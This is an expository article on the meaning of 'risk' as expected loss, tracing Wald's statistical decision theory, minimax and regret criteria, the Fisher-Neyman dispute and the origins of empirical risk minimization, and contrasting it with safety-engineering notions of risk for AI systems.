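# Risk as expected loss in statistics, machine learning and AI safety

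## The two meanings of "risk"

In statistics and machine learning, risk is the expected value of a loss function, usually written R = E[L]. The loss function measures numerically how bad a decision or prediction is, given the truth. In safety engineering, and more loosely in ordinary speech, risk concerns harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of technical standards that engineers usually cite as ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. The first sense can be called statistical risk and the second safety risk.

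Engineers who want to use machine learning in aircraft or cars need both meanings of "risk". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the statistical formula a few pages after the aviation industry's definition of safety risk, and adds in a footnote that the statistical notion "has no relation with the safety risk". The two quantities are equal when three conditions hold, so the footnote is a useful warning but goes too far. A reader who sees "risk" in a paper on AI needs to know whether those conditions hold.

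### Loss, probability and expectation

Suppose a model predicts how many days a parcel will take to arrive. Its prediction is right for 70% of parcels, off by one day for 20% and off by two days for 10%. A loss function assigns a number to each outcome. The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for any wrong one. The absolute loss is the size of the error in days (0, 1 or 2), and the squared loss is the square of the error (0, 1 or 4). All three are common, and the model's designer chooses which to use.

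The percentages form a probability distribution, which lists every possible outcome with its probability. The probabilities add up to 1. The expected value, or expectation, of the loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For the squared loss it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. No single parcel produces a loss of 0.6, but the average loss per parcel approaches 0.6 over a long run of parcels.

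For the same parcels, the model has a statistical risk of 0.3 under the zero-one loss and 0.4 under the absolute loss. Its risk also depends on the distribution. If in December the model is exactly right for only 50% of parcels, one day out for 20% and two days out for 30%, its risk under the squared loss rises from 0.6 to 1.4. A figure for statistical risk therefore means little without the loss and the distribution used to calculate it.

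In general notation, a predictor h receives an input X and returns a prediction h(X), and the loss function L compares that prediction with the true answer Y:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) takes the expectation over a whole population of inputs and answers. Calling this expected loss "risk" goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Researchers in the field have also ordinarily taken good performance to mean a small average loss on new data. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) points out that the average is only one property of the distribution of losses, alongside the median, the variance and others, and that a model with the best possible average may still do badly on rare but catastrophic events.

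The loss in the formula need not represent harm. The mathematics is the same for a late parcel, a dull film recommendation or a death.

### Probability and severity of harm

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner.

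According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The assessment has to cover a product's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. An engineer assessing safety therefore compares a risk with a limit, whereas someone training a model searches for the available predictor with the lowest statistical risk. The risk from the best available model may still be above the limit.

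Guide 51 refers to a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. One way is to multiply them. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter for engineering students, an event with probability p per year and damage of d euros has a risk of p × d euros per year, which is its expected damage. For example, a flood that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a given year and would cost €2 million has a risk of €10,000 per year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) traces this usage in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American study of accidents at nuclear power plants, and describes it as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. This version of safety risk is the closest to statistical risk, because it uses the same formula with damage in place of loss.

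Other engineers keep probability and severity apart. In aviation, they give each failure a severity class, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the class limits how often the failure may happen. On a large transport aircraft, the loss of a function as critical as flight control may happen at most once in a billion hours, and no single failure may cause it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies a similar scheme to a language model. Her example hazard is biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", a band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She lists the two ratings separately and does not multiply them.

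### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick had a principled reason for not multiplying. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

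R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To draw what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. The running total at each level of damage is the probability of damage at least that great. The curve plots this probability against the level of damage, and it falls as the damage grows.

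Defining risk as "probability times consequence" equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, which Kaplan and Garrick say are "clearly not the same thing at all". When there are many scenarios, this definition reduces the whole curve to its mean, but they insist that the risk is the curve. They allow that an analyst who must rank two designs can weight each level of damage by a utility function, a scale of how much it matters, and take an expectation, though this discards a great deal of information. They also consider a single curve insufficient. Analysts are usually unsure how frequent each scenario is, so the full picture is a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Since no list of scenarios is ever complete, they add a category for everything nobody has thought of and give it a probability too.

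Economists and investors also use the word in other senses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) mentions variability under uncertainty in economics and uncertainty about returns in finance before adopting the Guide 51 definition for AI. The portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz and others developed in the 1950s measures risk by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an outcome from the average. An investment that is certain to lose a tenth of its value has a standard deviation of zero and so no risk on this measure. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1970 that a prospect becomes riskier when probability moves from the centre of its distribution to the tails while the mean stays the same. Such a shift in a distribution of losses would leave the statistical risk unchanged.

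### When the two meanings coincide

Statistical risk equals safety risk, understood as expected harm, when the loss measures the severity of harm, the probability distribution is that of actual use, and averaging is the right way to combine outcomes. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) question whether ordinary machine learning meets any of them. Its losses are abstract distances between predicted and true values, its training data may not come from the true distribution, and arguments from long-run averages may not suit safety.

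Common loss functions do not reflect how severe an error is. The certification working group gives the example of a car whose camera has to detect pedestrians. If the detector misses a pedestrian, somebody may be injured, and the group classes this error as catastrophic. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car may brake abruptly, which is less serious. The zero-one loss assigns a value of 1 to both errors.

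The choice of loss also changes what the best detector does. By a standard result in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the detector with the lowest statistical risk reports a pedestrian whenever

P(pedestrian) ≥ (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × P(no pedestrian)

provided that correct answers cost nothing. With equal costs the threshold is a probability of one half. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 1/101, just under 1%. A detector that is optimal under the zero-one loss would thus report nothing when there was a 30% chance of a person in the road.

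An obvious remedy is to include the harm in the loss. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes a proposal in which the loss depends on the situation X as well as on the prediction and the truth, and a safe model is one that minimises the expected harm. The paper's own footnote leaves out this case. The remedy requires somebody to put deaths, injuries and broken property on a single scale, and engineers often use money for this. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to let damage have several dimensions and to draw a risk surface instead of the curve.

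Measuring loss in units of harm does not help if the average is taken over the wrong cases. Developers measure errors on a dataset, and the working group warns that the resulting probabilities cannot be used directly as indicators of safety on the road. One reason is that statistical risk is measured per prediction, while safety engineers count failures per hour, which depend on exposure. By the group's arithmetic, a detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand has 60 × 10⁻³, or 0.06, failures per hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. The same error rate therefore produces failure rates that differ by a factor of sixty. Another reason is that a dataset of ordinary cases may contain no examples of foreseeable misuse.

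Averaging can be the wrong operation even when the loss counts deaths and the probabilities are exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who values deaths equally and minimises the expected number must choose the second. This rules out a special aversion to large disasters, which is a common form of caution. One reply is to include that aversion in the loss. If an accident that kills fifty people counts for more than 100 single deaths, the first option has the lower expected loss. Averaging is harder to defend in this way when the objection is about fairness. Someone minimising expected deaths would also expose one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed rather than expose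 a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 each, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Two very different records of errors can also have the same average loss. Suppose two AI systems each handle a million requests. System A makes 10,000 errors, each with a loss of 1. System B makes 999 errors with a loss of 1 and one error with a loss of 9,001. Each system's losses total 10,000, so both have an expected loss of 0.01 per request.

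## Wald's risk function

Statisticians took the name "risk" for expected loss from the mathematician Abraham Wald. MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (R)* dates the terms "risk" and "risk function" in this sense to an article he published in 1939. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already described the quantity. Neyman's *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) quotes a German translation in which Gauss compares measurement to a game of chance in which the player can only lose. The "Risiko" of the game is the player's expected loss. Gauss admitted that the loss assigned to a given error is partly a matter of discretion. He chose the square of the error because it is the simplest function that is always positive, while Pierre-Simon Laplace had used the absolute value.

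Gauss's "Risiko" is a single number once the probabilities are known. Wald dealt with the more common case in which the statistician does not know them. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), Wald's 1939 article already contained the main concepts of statistical decision theory, though not always under their present names. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) developed them into a general theory, in which the risk of a procedure is a function with one value for each probability distribution that might be the true one.

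### Losses, decision rules and the cost of observation

Wald's first example is a factory lot of N units, of which an unknown proportion p are defective. A buyer has to accept or reject the lot, and would prefer to accept it if p is below some value p₀ and reject it if p is above p₀. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer has to decide based on a random sample.

The unknown in such a problem is the distribution F that generates the observations. The statistician knows only that F belongs to a set Ω of candidates, and for the lot each value of p gives one candidate. Later writers call the candidates states of nature. A "weight function" W(F, d), which statisticians now call a loss function, gives the loss from decision d when F is the true distribution. Wald calls a decision correct if its loss is zero. For the lot he suggests losses that grow with the size of the mistake:

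W(p, accept) = c₁(p − p₀) if p > p₀, and 0 otherwise

W(p, reject) = c₂(p₀ − p) if p < p₀, and 0 otherwise

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how serious each kind of mistake is.

A decision rule δ specifies what the buyer does for every sample that could turn up. It also covers how many units to inspect and when to stop, and it may leave some choices to a chance device such as a coin. The risk of the rule is

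r(F, δ) = expected loss from the final decision + expected cost of the observations

where both expectations assume that F is the true distribution. The second term reflects Wald's wartime work on quality control, where testing a round of ammunition destroys it. When all the rules under comparison use the same number of observations, the cost is the same for each and Wald leaves it out. Later usage generally leaves it out as well, so the risk of a trained model is an expected loss and nothing more.

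A simplified inspection problem shows how to calculate risk. Suppose every lot is large and either good, with 2% of its units defective, or bad, with 20%. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, and the inspector tests ten units. A strict inspector, who rejects the lot if any of the ten is defective, wrongly rejects a good lot with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183 and wrongly accepts a bad lot with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. Because each error has a loss of 1, these probabilities are also the strict rule's risks for good and bad lots, leaving out the cost of inspection. A lenient inspector, who rejects the lot only if two or more units are defective, has a risk of 0.016 if the lot is good and 0.376 if it is bad.

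These figures describe a rule before anyone has drawn a sample. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald judged rules as procedures, by their average performance over repeated samples. The strict rule's 0.107 is therefore not the probability that a lot that passed inspection is bad. That probability also depends on how common bad lots are, which the risk function does not specify.

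### When one rule is better than another

Wald calls a rule uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher under any F in Ω and is lower under at least one. His example uses nine observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean θ. The experimenter has to decide whether θ is below zero, using the sign of either the average or the median of the observations. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, unless θ is within a small distance ρ of zero, in which case the loss is zero for either decision.

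Suppose the true mean is 0.5 and ρ is smaller than 0.5. The average of nine observations has a standard deviation of one third, so it falls below zero with probability 0.067. Each observation falls below zero with probability 0.309, and the median does so when at least five of the nine do, which has probability 0.110. At a true mean of 1, the error probabilities are about 0.001 for the average and 0.007 for the median. Wald states that the average has the lower risk at every θ outside the small zone around zero, and inside the zone the risks are equal. The average is therefore uniformly better, and the experimenter can prefer it without any opinion about which values of θ are likely.

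Stopping early can lower the risk further, because observations cost money. In Wald's third rule, the experimenter takes four observations and stops if their average is at least some distance a from zero. Otherwise the experimenter takes five more and decides by the average of all nine. If a is 1 and the true mean is 1, the experimenter stops after four observations about half the time, and so needs 6.5 on average instead of nine. The probability of error hardly changes.

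In most comparisons, neither rule is uniformly better. For example, the strict inspector has the lower risk when the lot is bad, but the lenient inspector has the lower risk when it is good. Risk functions therefore only partially order decision rules. Wald calls a rule admissible if no other rule is uniformly better. Manski writes that the advice to avoid inadmissible rules is almost universally accepted, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among admissible ones.

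Admissibility is a weak recommendation. Under squared loss, a rule that always estimates a proportion p as 0.5, whatever the data, is admissible. Its risk is zero when p is exactly 0.5. Any uniformly better rule would also need zero risk there, and no other rule has it. Some sensible rules, however, are inadmissible. Wald shows that if the mean of a normal distribution is certain to lie in a finite interval, the sample average is an inadmissible estimate of it under squared loss. The estimate remains inadmissible even if the statistician replaces any value that falls outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

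### Bayes rules and minimax rules

To pick a single rule, the statistician has to reduce each risk function to one number. One method is to average it. A prior distribution gives each F in Ω a probability before the data arrive, and the rule with the smallest average risk under that prior is the Bayes rule for it. When there are only two candidate distributions and both errors have the same loss, Wald's formula for the Bayes rule is a comparison of two ratios. For the lots, the inspector should reject whenever

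P(sample | bad) ÷ P(sample | good) > P(good) ÷ P(bad)

A sample of ten with one defective is 1.6 times as probable from a bad lot as from a good one, and a sample with two defectives is 19.7 times as probable. An inspector who expects nine good lots for every bad one should therefore accept a lot after finding one defective and reject it after finding two. An inspector who expects equal numbers of good and bad lots should reject after finding one.

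Wald wrote that in many problems a statistician cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He studied Bayes rules mainly because of a theorem that, under fairly weak conditions, any rule outside the class of Bayes rules has a uniformly better rule inside it. In some problems the class has to include certain limits of Bayes rules. Even a statistician who rejects priors can therefore confine the search to this class without losing anything.

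The other method is to compare rules by the largest value of their risk functions over Ω. A minimax rule minimizes this largest risk. In the inspection problem, the largest risk is 0.183 for the strict rule and 0.376 for the lenient rule. The inspector can reduce the largest risk further by rejecting every lot with two or more defectives and rejecting lots with exactly one defective with probability 0.83. The risk is then 0.154 whether the lot is good or bad, and no other rule has a smaller maximum.

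Wald proved that under general conditions a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule, even though the definition of minimax uses no prior. An average cannot exceed the largest of its values, so for any prior, the smallest average risk that a rule can achieve is no greater than the minimax risk. The least favourable prior makes this smallest average as large as possible. In the lot example, it gives a good lot a probability of 0.617. Finding one defective then leaves the odds exactly even, so the inspector loses nothing by choosing at random, and the smallest achievable average risk is 0.154, the same as the minimax risk. If 90% of lots were good, the inspector could achieve an average risk of 0.052.

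When the largest of these averages equals the minimax risk, as it does here, the minimax rule must be Bayes for the least favourable prior, because its average risk under that prior is at most 0.154 and no rule's average is lower than that. Schneeweiss gives one set of sufficient conditions, a bounded loss and a compact set of decisions. Compact means roughly that a finite number of decisions can approximate all the others as closely as desired. In the article *Statistical Decision Functions*, which has the same title as the book, Wald (1949) had already removed an earlier requirement that the loss be continuous, so that the results would cover losses that jump from 0 to 1.

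### The game against Nature

Wald took the link between minimax and Bayes rules from John von Neumann's theory of games. He treated the statistical problem as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Nature chooses the distribution F and the experimenter chooses the rule δ, neither knowing the other's choice, and the risk is the amount the experimenter loses. A prior is a random strategy for Nature, and the least favourable prior is Nature's minimax strategy.

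Von Neumann had proved that when both players have a finite number of strategies, the largest win that one can guarantee equals the smallest loss that the other can guarantee not to exceed. Statistical problems usually have infinitely many distributions and rules, and the equality can then fail. In Wald's counterexample, each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. Whatever method a player uses to pick a number, an opponent who knows the method can name one large enough to win almost every time. Much of the 1950 book establishes conditions that exclude such cases.

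Wald saw one flaw in the analogy with a game. The experimenter wants a small risk, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to behave as if Nature wished to maximize the risk, and he pointed out that the theory of games yields the theorems about admissible rules in any case. Wald's Nature is also more limited than an attacker on a machine-learning model, because it chooses one distribution for the whole problem, while the attacker may alter each input.

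The worst state of nature is not necessarily likely just because the true state is unknown. The drawback of acting as though it were likely is easiest to see in an estimation problem.

### Estimating a proportion from 100 observations

Suppose an inspector tests 100 units and finds x defectives. The usual estimate of the proportion p is x/100. Under squared loss its risk is its variance, p(1 − p)/100, which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.0025. For N observations Wald gives the minimax estimate

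(x/√N + ½) ÷ (1 + √N)

and credits it to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, noting that H. Rubin had found it before them. With N = 100 it is (x + 5)/110. The inspector in effect adds ten imaginary units to the sample, five of them defective.

The imaginary units pull the estimate towards one half. This introduces a bias but reduces the variance, and under squared loss the risk is the variance plus the square of the bias:

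variance = 100p(1 − p) ÷ 12,100

squared bias = 25(1 − 2p)² ÷ 12,100 = [25 − 100p(1 − p)] ÷ 12,100

The terms containing p cancel, leaving 25/12,100, or about 0.00207, for every value of p. The estimate is also the Bayes estimate for a prior with density proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁴. A Bayes rule with constant risk must be minimax. Its average risk equals its maximum risk, so a rule with a smaller maximum would also have a smaller average, which is impossible because a Bayes rule minimizes average risk under its prior.

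| True proportion p | Risk of the usual estimate | Risk of the minimax estimate | Minimax risk ÷ usual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.00207 | 21 |

The minimax estimate has lower risk than the usual estimate when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71, by at most 17%. At p = 0.01, its risk is about 21 times as high. An inspector using the minimax estimate would report a defect rate of 5.5% after finding one defective item in 100, and 4.5% after finding none.

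The least favourable prior explains these results. It puts about 96% of its probability on values of p between 0.2 and 0.8, and only about 1 in 30,000 on values below 0.05. Few people who inspect factory goods or estimate rare failures would choose such a prior. The prior also changes with the sample size. With 10,000 observations, it concentrates much more closely around one half, and the minimax estimate is better only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57, by at most 2%.

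A defender of minimax can reply that the fault lies in the loss function. Squared loss treats an error of two percentage points as equally serious whether the true rate p is 50% or 1%. If the statistician divides the squared error by p(1 − p), a given error counts for more when p is near 0 or 1, and the usual estimate has a constant risk of 0.01 and is itself minimax. The minimax criterion guards against the state of nature that is worst under the chosen loss, so changing the loss can change both that state and the minimax rule.

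### Savage's objection and minimax regret

The American statistician Leonard Savage made a more general objection in 1951, soon after Wald's book appeared. If some state of nature is bad whatever one does, minimax can select a procedure based on that state alone, despite large avoidable losses in other states. It may even select a procedure that ignores good evidence.

Suppose the owner of a boat doesn't know whether its engine is sound or worn out. Replacing the engine costs €10,000, or €9,000 if the old one is sound, because she can then sell it for €1,000. Keeping a sound engine costs nothing, but keeping a worn-out one leads to a breakdown and a total bill of €11,000. A mechanic offers a free test that is right 99% of the time in either case. If the owner follows the test, her expected cost is €90 when the engine is sound and €10,010 when it is worn out. If she always replaces the engine,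 the cost is €9,000 when it is sound and €10,000 when it is worn out. The minimax rule is to always replace the engine, because that gives the lowest worst-case expected cost, even though it saves only €10 over following the test when the engine is worn out and costs €8,910 more when it is sound.

Savage proposed measuring each outcome by its regret, the difference between its loss and the smallest loss available in the same state. If the engine is worn out, the smallest available loss is €10,000, so replacing it has no regret and a breakdown has a regret of €1,000. Following the test has a largest expected regret of €90, compared with €9,000 for always replacing the engine. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest expected regret. Manski describes such a choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal" across the states.

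The objection mostly doesn't apply to Wald's own examples. In the acceptance problem, and in estimation under squared loss, every state has a correct decision with zero loss, so loss equals regret. Savage's remedy therefore doesn't help in the binomial example, where the minimax-regret estimate is still (x + 5)/110, with the same high risk when defects are rare.

Regret also has a drawback, because it depends on which options are available. Suppose option A has losses of 2 and 6 in two possible states, and option B has losses of 5 and 4. The largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so minimizing the largest regret selects A. Now add option C, with losses of 10 and 0. The best available loss in the second state falls from 4 to 0, and the largest regrets become 6 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. The criterion now selects B, even though the losses of A and B are unchanged and C is not selected.

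### Errors that cost lives and errors that cost money

All these criteria need a numerical loss. Wald acknowledged that assigning one may be difficult and that the resulting function may be complicated. He therefore suggested simplifying the loss by choosing a cut-off, then replacing every loss below it with 0 and every loss at or above it with 1. The cut-off may differ between states of nature. Where no numerical losses exist, it is enough to sort the decisions in each state into right and wrong.

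For the factory lot, Wald picks a value p₁ below p₀ and a value p₂ above it. Accepting the lot is an error only if p exceeds p₂, and rejecting it is an error only if p is at or below p₁. He expected this simplification to be satisfactory for many practical purposes, but it ignores the severity of an error except in the choice of cut-offs. If p₀ = 5% and p₂ = 8%, accepting a lot with 40% defectives is almost nine times as bad as accepting one with 9% under the original loss, but both mistakes have a loss of 1 under the simplified loss. Apart from the cost of observation, the risk is now the probability of a wrong decision.

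Wald also discussed errors that do not belong on a common scale. In Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing, the statistician first limits the probability of one kind of error, for example to 5%, and then looks for the test within that limit that has the lowest probability of the other kind. Wald showed that both probabilities are values of his risk function under a 0/1 loss. He thought separate limits might be desirable when errors are "of completely different kinds", and gave the example of one error that may cause deaths and others that cost money. His general theory still applies in such cases, because the statistician can exclude rules that break the limit before looking for the best of the rest. Aviation engineers follow a similar principle when they use the severity class of a failure to set how often it may happen.

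Suppose the lots in the earlier example contain parachutes, and the buyer insists on accepting no more than 5% of bad lots. The buyer can set this limit without putting a price on a life. An inspector who rejects a lot on finding any defective parachute has to test 14, since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044 and 0.8¹³ is 0.055. The same rule rejects about 25% of good lots.

The limit nevertheless implies a range for how serious one error is relative to the other. If 1% of lots are bad, rejecting on any defective among 14 units is the Bayes rule only when accepting a bad lot is between about 140 and 1,700 times as serious as rejecting a good one. A buyer who finds that range too low or too high has a reason to change the limit. With separate bounds, the buyer does not have to state this ratio in advance, but still has to trade one error against the other.

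### Fisher's attack and Neyman's answer

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had developed much of the theory of significance tests and experimental design, objected to the whole approach in a 1955 article. According to Neyman, Fisher's main charge was that Neyman, Pearson, Wald and others had confused scientific research with industrial acceptance sampling. Fisher saw this confusion in their "cost function for faulty judgments", which he considered suited to Russian and American mentalities. A scientist testing a hypothesis may not face the kind of decision a buyer does, who has to accept or reject a lot and can work out what a mistake would cost.

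Fisher applied the same criticism to errors of the second kind, in which a test fails to reject a false hypothesis. He argued that nobody can calculate their frequency or magnitude from the hypothesis under test alone, and that they would never have entered the theory of significance tests if those tests had not been confused with acceptance sampling. Neyman agreed about the calculation, but replied that a well-posed problem also specifies the alternative hypotheses, which make it possible to calculate the probabilities. He added that a scientist who designs an experiment ordinarily has at least a rough idea of the alternatives.

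Neyman then turned to Fisher's field, agricultural experiments. In a factorial trial, researchers apply combinations of treatments, such as nitrogen and phosphate, to different plots. The treatments interact if the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended trials with three or fewer repetitions, and when a test found no significant interaction, they judged each treatment by its average effect. Yates wrote that the averages "may be taken" as the appropriate measures, and Neyman asked whether this was inductive reasoning or a decision to take a certain action. He had shown in 1935 that with only three repetitions, errors of the second kind, in this case missing a real interaction, could produce entirely misleading results far more often than one would expect from the significance level.

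Neyman answered the charge about cost functions with the passage from Gauss, which shows that the idea is much older than industrial sampling. This is a weak answer to Fisher, because Gauss attached losses to errors of measurement, and his example does not establish that accepting a scientific hypothesis has a loss of the same kind. The field trials are better evidence, because farmers act on the results and a missed interaction can lead to bad advice. They are also close to the practical decisions that best suit Wald's theory. Wald conceded that a numerical loss may be hard to set up for scientific hypotheses, and he offered the 0/1 loss as a substitute.

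Fisher also claimed that Wald's book hardly dealt with the design of experiments. Neyman counted references to experimentation on 58 of its 167 pages. He likened Fisher's methods to tactics, because they concern the arrangement of a single experiment, and Wald's theory to strategy, because it covers a sequence of experiments in which each result helps determine what to do next.

The two men wanted different things from statistics. Manski observes that a rule in Wald's theory maps data to an action and need not include any conclusion about the true state of nature. The main criteria for choosing a rule don't refer to such a conclusion either. This suits a buyer deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods, but a scientist who wants to know how strongly the data support a hypothesis also needs a measure of evidence, which the risk function does not supply.

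## From Wald to empirical risk minimization

A learning algorithm is a decision rule in Wald's sense. Its data are a training set of examples with known answers, and its decision is the choice of a model. In Wald's theory, its risk is its loss averaged over all the training sets it might receive. But in machine learning, "risk" usually means the expected loss of a single trained model on new examples. In *Risk vs Risk*, a lecture note for his course on statistical learning theory, Kakade recommends avoiding the word in machine learning unless it has its statistical meaning. He calls a model's expected loss its "average loss" in the course.

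### The risk of a procedure and the risk of a model

Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict whether parcels will be late but knows nothing about them in advance. It has two models to choose from, "always on time" and "always late". If 70% of parcels arrive on time, the models' risks under the zero-one loss are 0.3 and 0.7. These are risks in the machine-learning sense because each is a fixed model's average loss over future parcels.

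The firm doesn't know that 70% of parcels are on time, so it looks at three past parcels and adopts the model that agrees with the majority. The probability that most of the three are late is 0.216. The risk of this procedure is 0.784 × 0.3 + 0.216 × 0.7 = 0.386, an average over training sets as well as future parcels. The risk also varies with the state of nature. It is 0.122 if 90% of parcels are on time, and 0.5 if half are.

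Kakade's closest analogue to statistical risk is expected regret, which is the expected risk of the learned model minus the risk of the best available model. For the delivery firm, this is 0.386 − 0.3 = 0.086. He observes that learning theorists usually prove instead that the regret is small with high probability over training sets. The firm's regret is zero with probability 0.784.

Both meanings fit Wald's scheme, but with different data and decisions. For a learning algorithm, the data are the training set and the decision is a model, while for a trained model, the data are a single input and the decision is a prediction. The strict inspector of the previous section can be seen as a trained model whose input is the ten test results. In Wald's theory, the inspector's rule has two risks, 0.183 for good lots and 0.107 for bad ones. Machine learning combines them into one risk, weighted by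 how often each kind of lot arrives. If 90% of lots are good, this risk is 0.175. The proportions of good and bad lots are the prior that Wald was reluctant to assume. In machine learning they are part of the unknown distribution, and the training set provides evidence about them.

Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning places a requirement on procedures. In a general form, a procedure has a loss of 1 if it returns a bad model, meaning one whose risk is more than a tolerance ε above the lowest available, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Its risk in Wald's sense is then the probability of returning a bad model, which must be small for every state of nature. The requirement thus combines Wald's 0/1 loss with his concern for the largest risk. With ε = 0.1, the delivery firm's probability of returning a bad model is 0.216 when 70% of parcels are on time, but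 nearly 0.43 when the share is just above 55%.

### The origins of empirical risk minimization

A model's true risk is its expected loss R(h), which nobody can calculate without knowing the distribution of X and Y. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n examples at hand:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing, from a stated class H of models, the one with the smallest R̂. In the 1991 conference paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik notes that many classical methods, including least squares and maximum likelihood, are instances of ERM. The practice is therefore much older than the name, but an account of when it works was missing.

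Highleyman (1962), in *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition*, looked for the linear rule that sorts patterns into classes with minimum loss. Chervonenkis (2015), in *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, credits Highleyman as the first to treat learning as the minimization of empirical risk, but calls his justification rather "wild". Highleyman reasoned that, by Bernoulli's theorem, the error frequency of any given rule approaches its error probability as examples accumulate, so the rule with the lowest empirical risk should approach the lowest true risk.

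Alexey Chervonenkis and Vladimir Vapnik were working on the same problem in Moscow. In 1963 they obtained a result for a finite list of N rules. A rule with an error probability above κ gets all n independent examples right with probability less than (1 − κ)ⁿ, so the probability that the list contains any such rule that gets them all right is less than N(1 − κ)ⁿ. With 1,000 rules, about 990 examples are enough to be 95% sure that every rule that makes no errors on the sample has an error probability of at most 1%.

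Their argument did not cover the infinitely many linear rules that Highleyman had considered. Two other Soviet researchers, Khurgin and Loginov, claimed that, with no restriction on the rules, about 300 examples would bring any such method within 10% of the minimum risk, and about 10,000 within 1%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis reviewed their paper in 1965 and described problems, even with linear rules, that needed arbitrarily long training sets. Khurgin argued that an estimate valid for any given rule must be valid for all of them at once. Chervonenkis replied that searching for the best rule is like going to a venereal clinic, where the chance that a person has syphilis is much higher than the very small chance for someone met at random in Moscow.

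A search through useless models has the same effect. Suppose 1,000 models independently guess yes-or-no answers at random, and a developer tests each on ten examples. The chance that a given model gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62%. The model with the lowest empirical risk will therefore probably have an empirical risk of 0, even though its true risk is 0.5. Bernoulli's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a model chosen before anyone has looked at the data, and in ERM the developer uses the data to choose the model.

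Khurgin complained that his critics were demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis replied that they were. Uniform convergence requires the largest gap between empirical and true risk over the whole class to shrink to zero.

### A bound for a finite class

For a finite class and a loss between 0 and 1, uniform convergence follows in two steps. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expectation. For one model chosen in advance,

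P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The second step allows for the search. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the |H| models in the class has a gap larger than ε is at most

2|H| exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability α and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − α, every model in the class satisfies

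|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/α) ÷ 2n )

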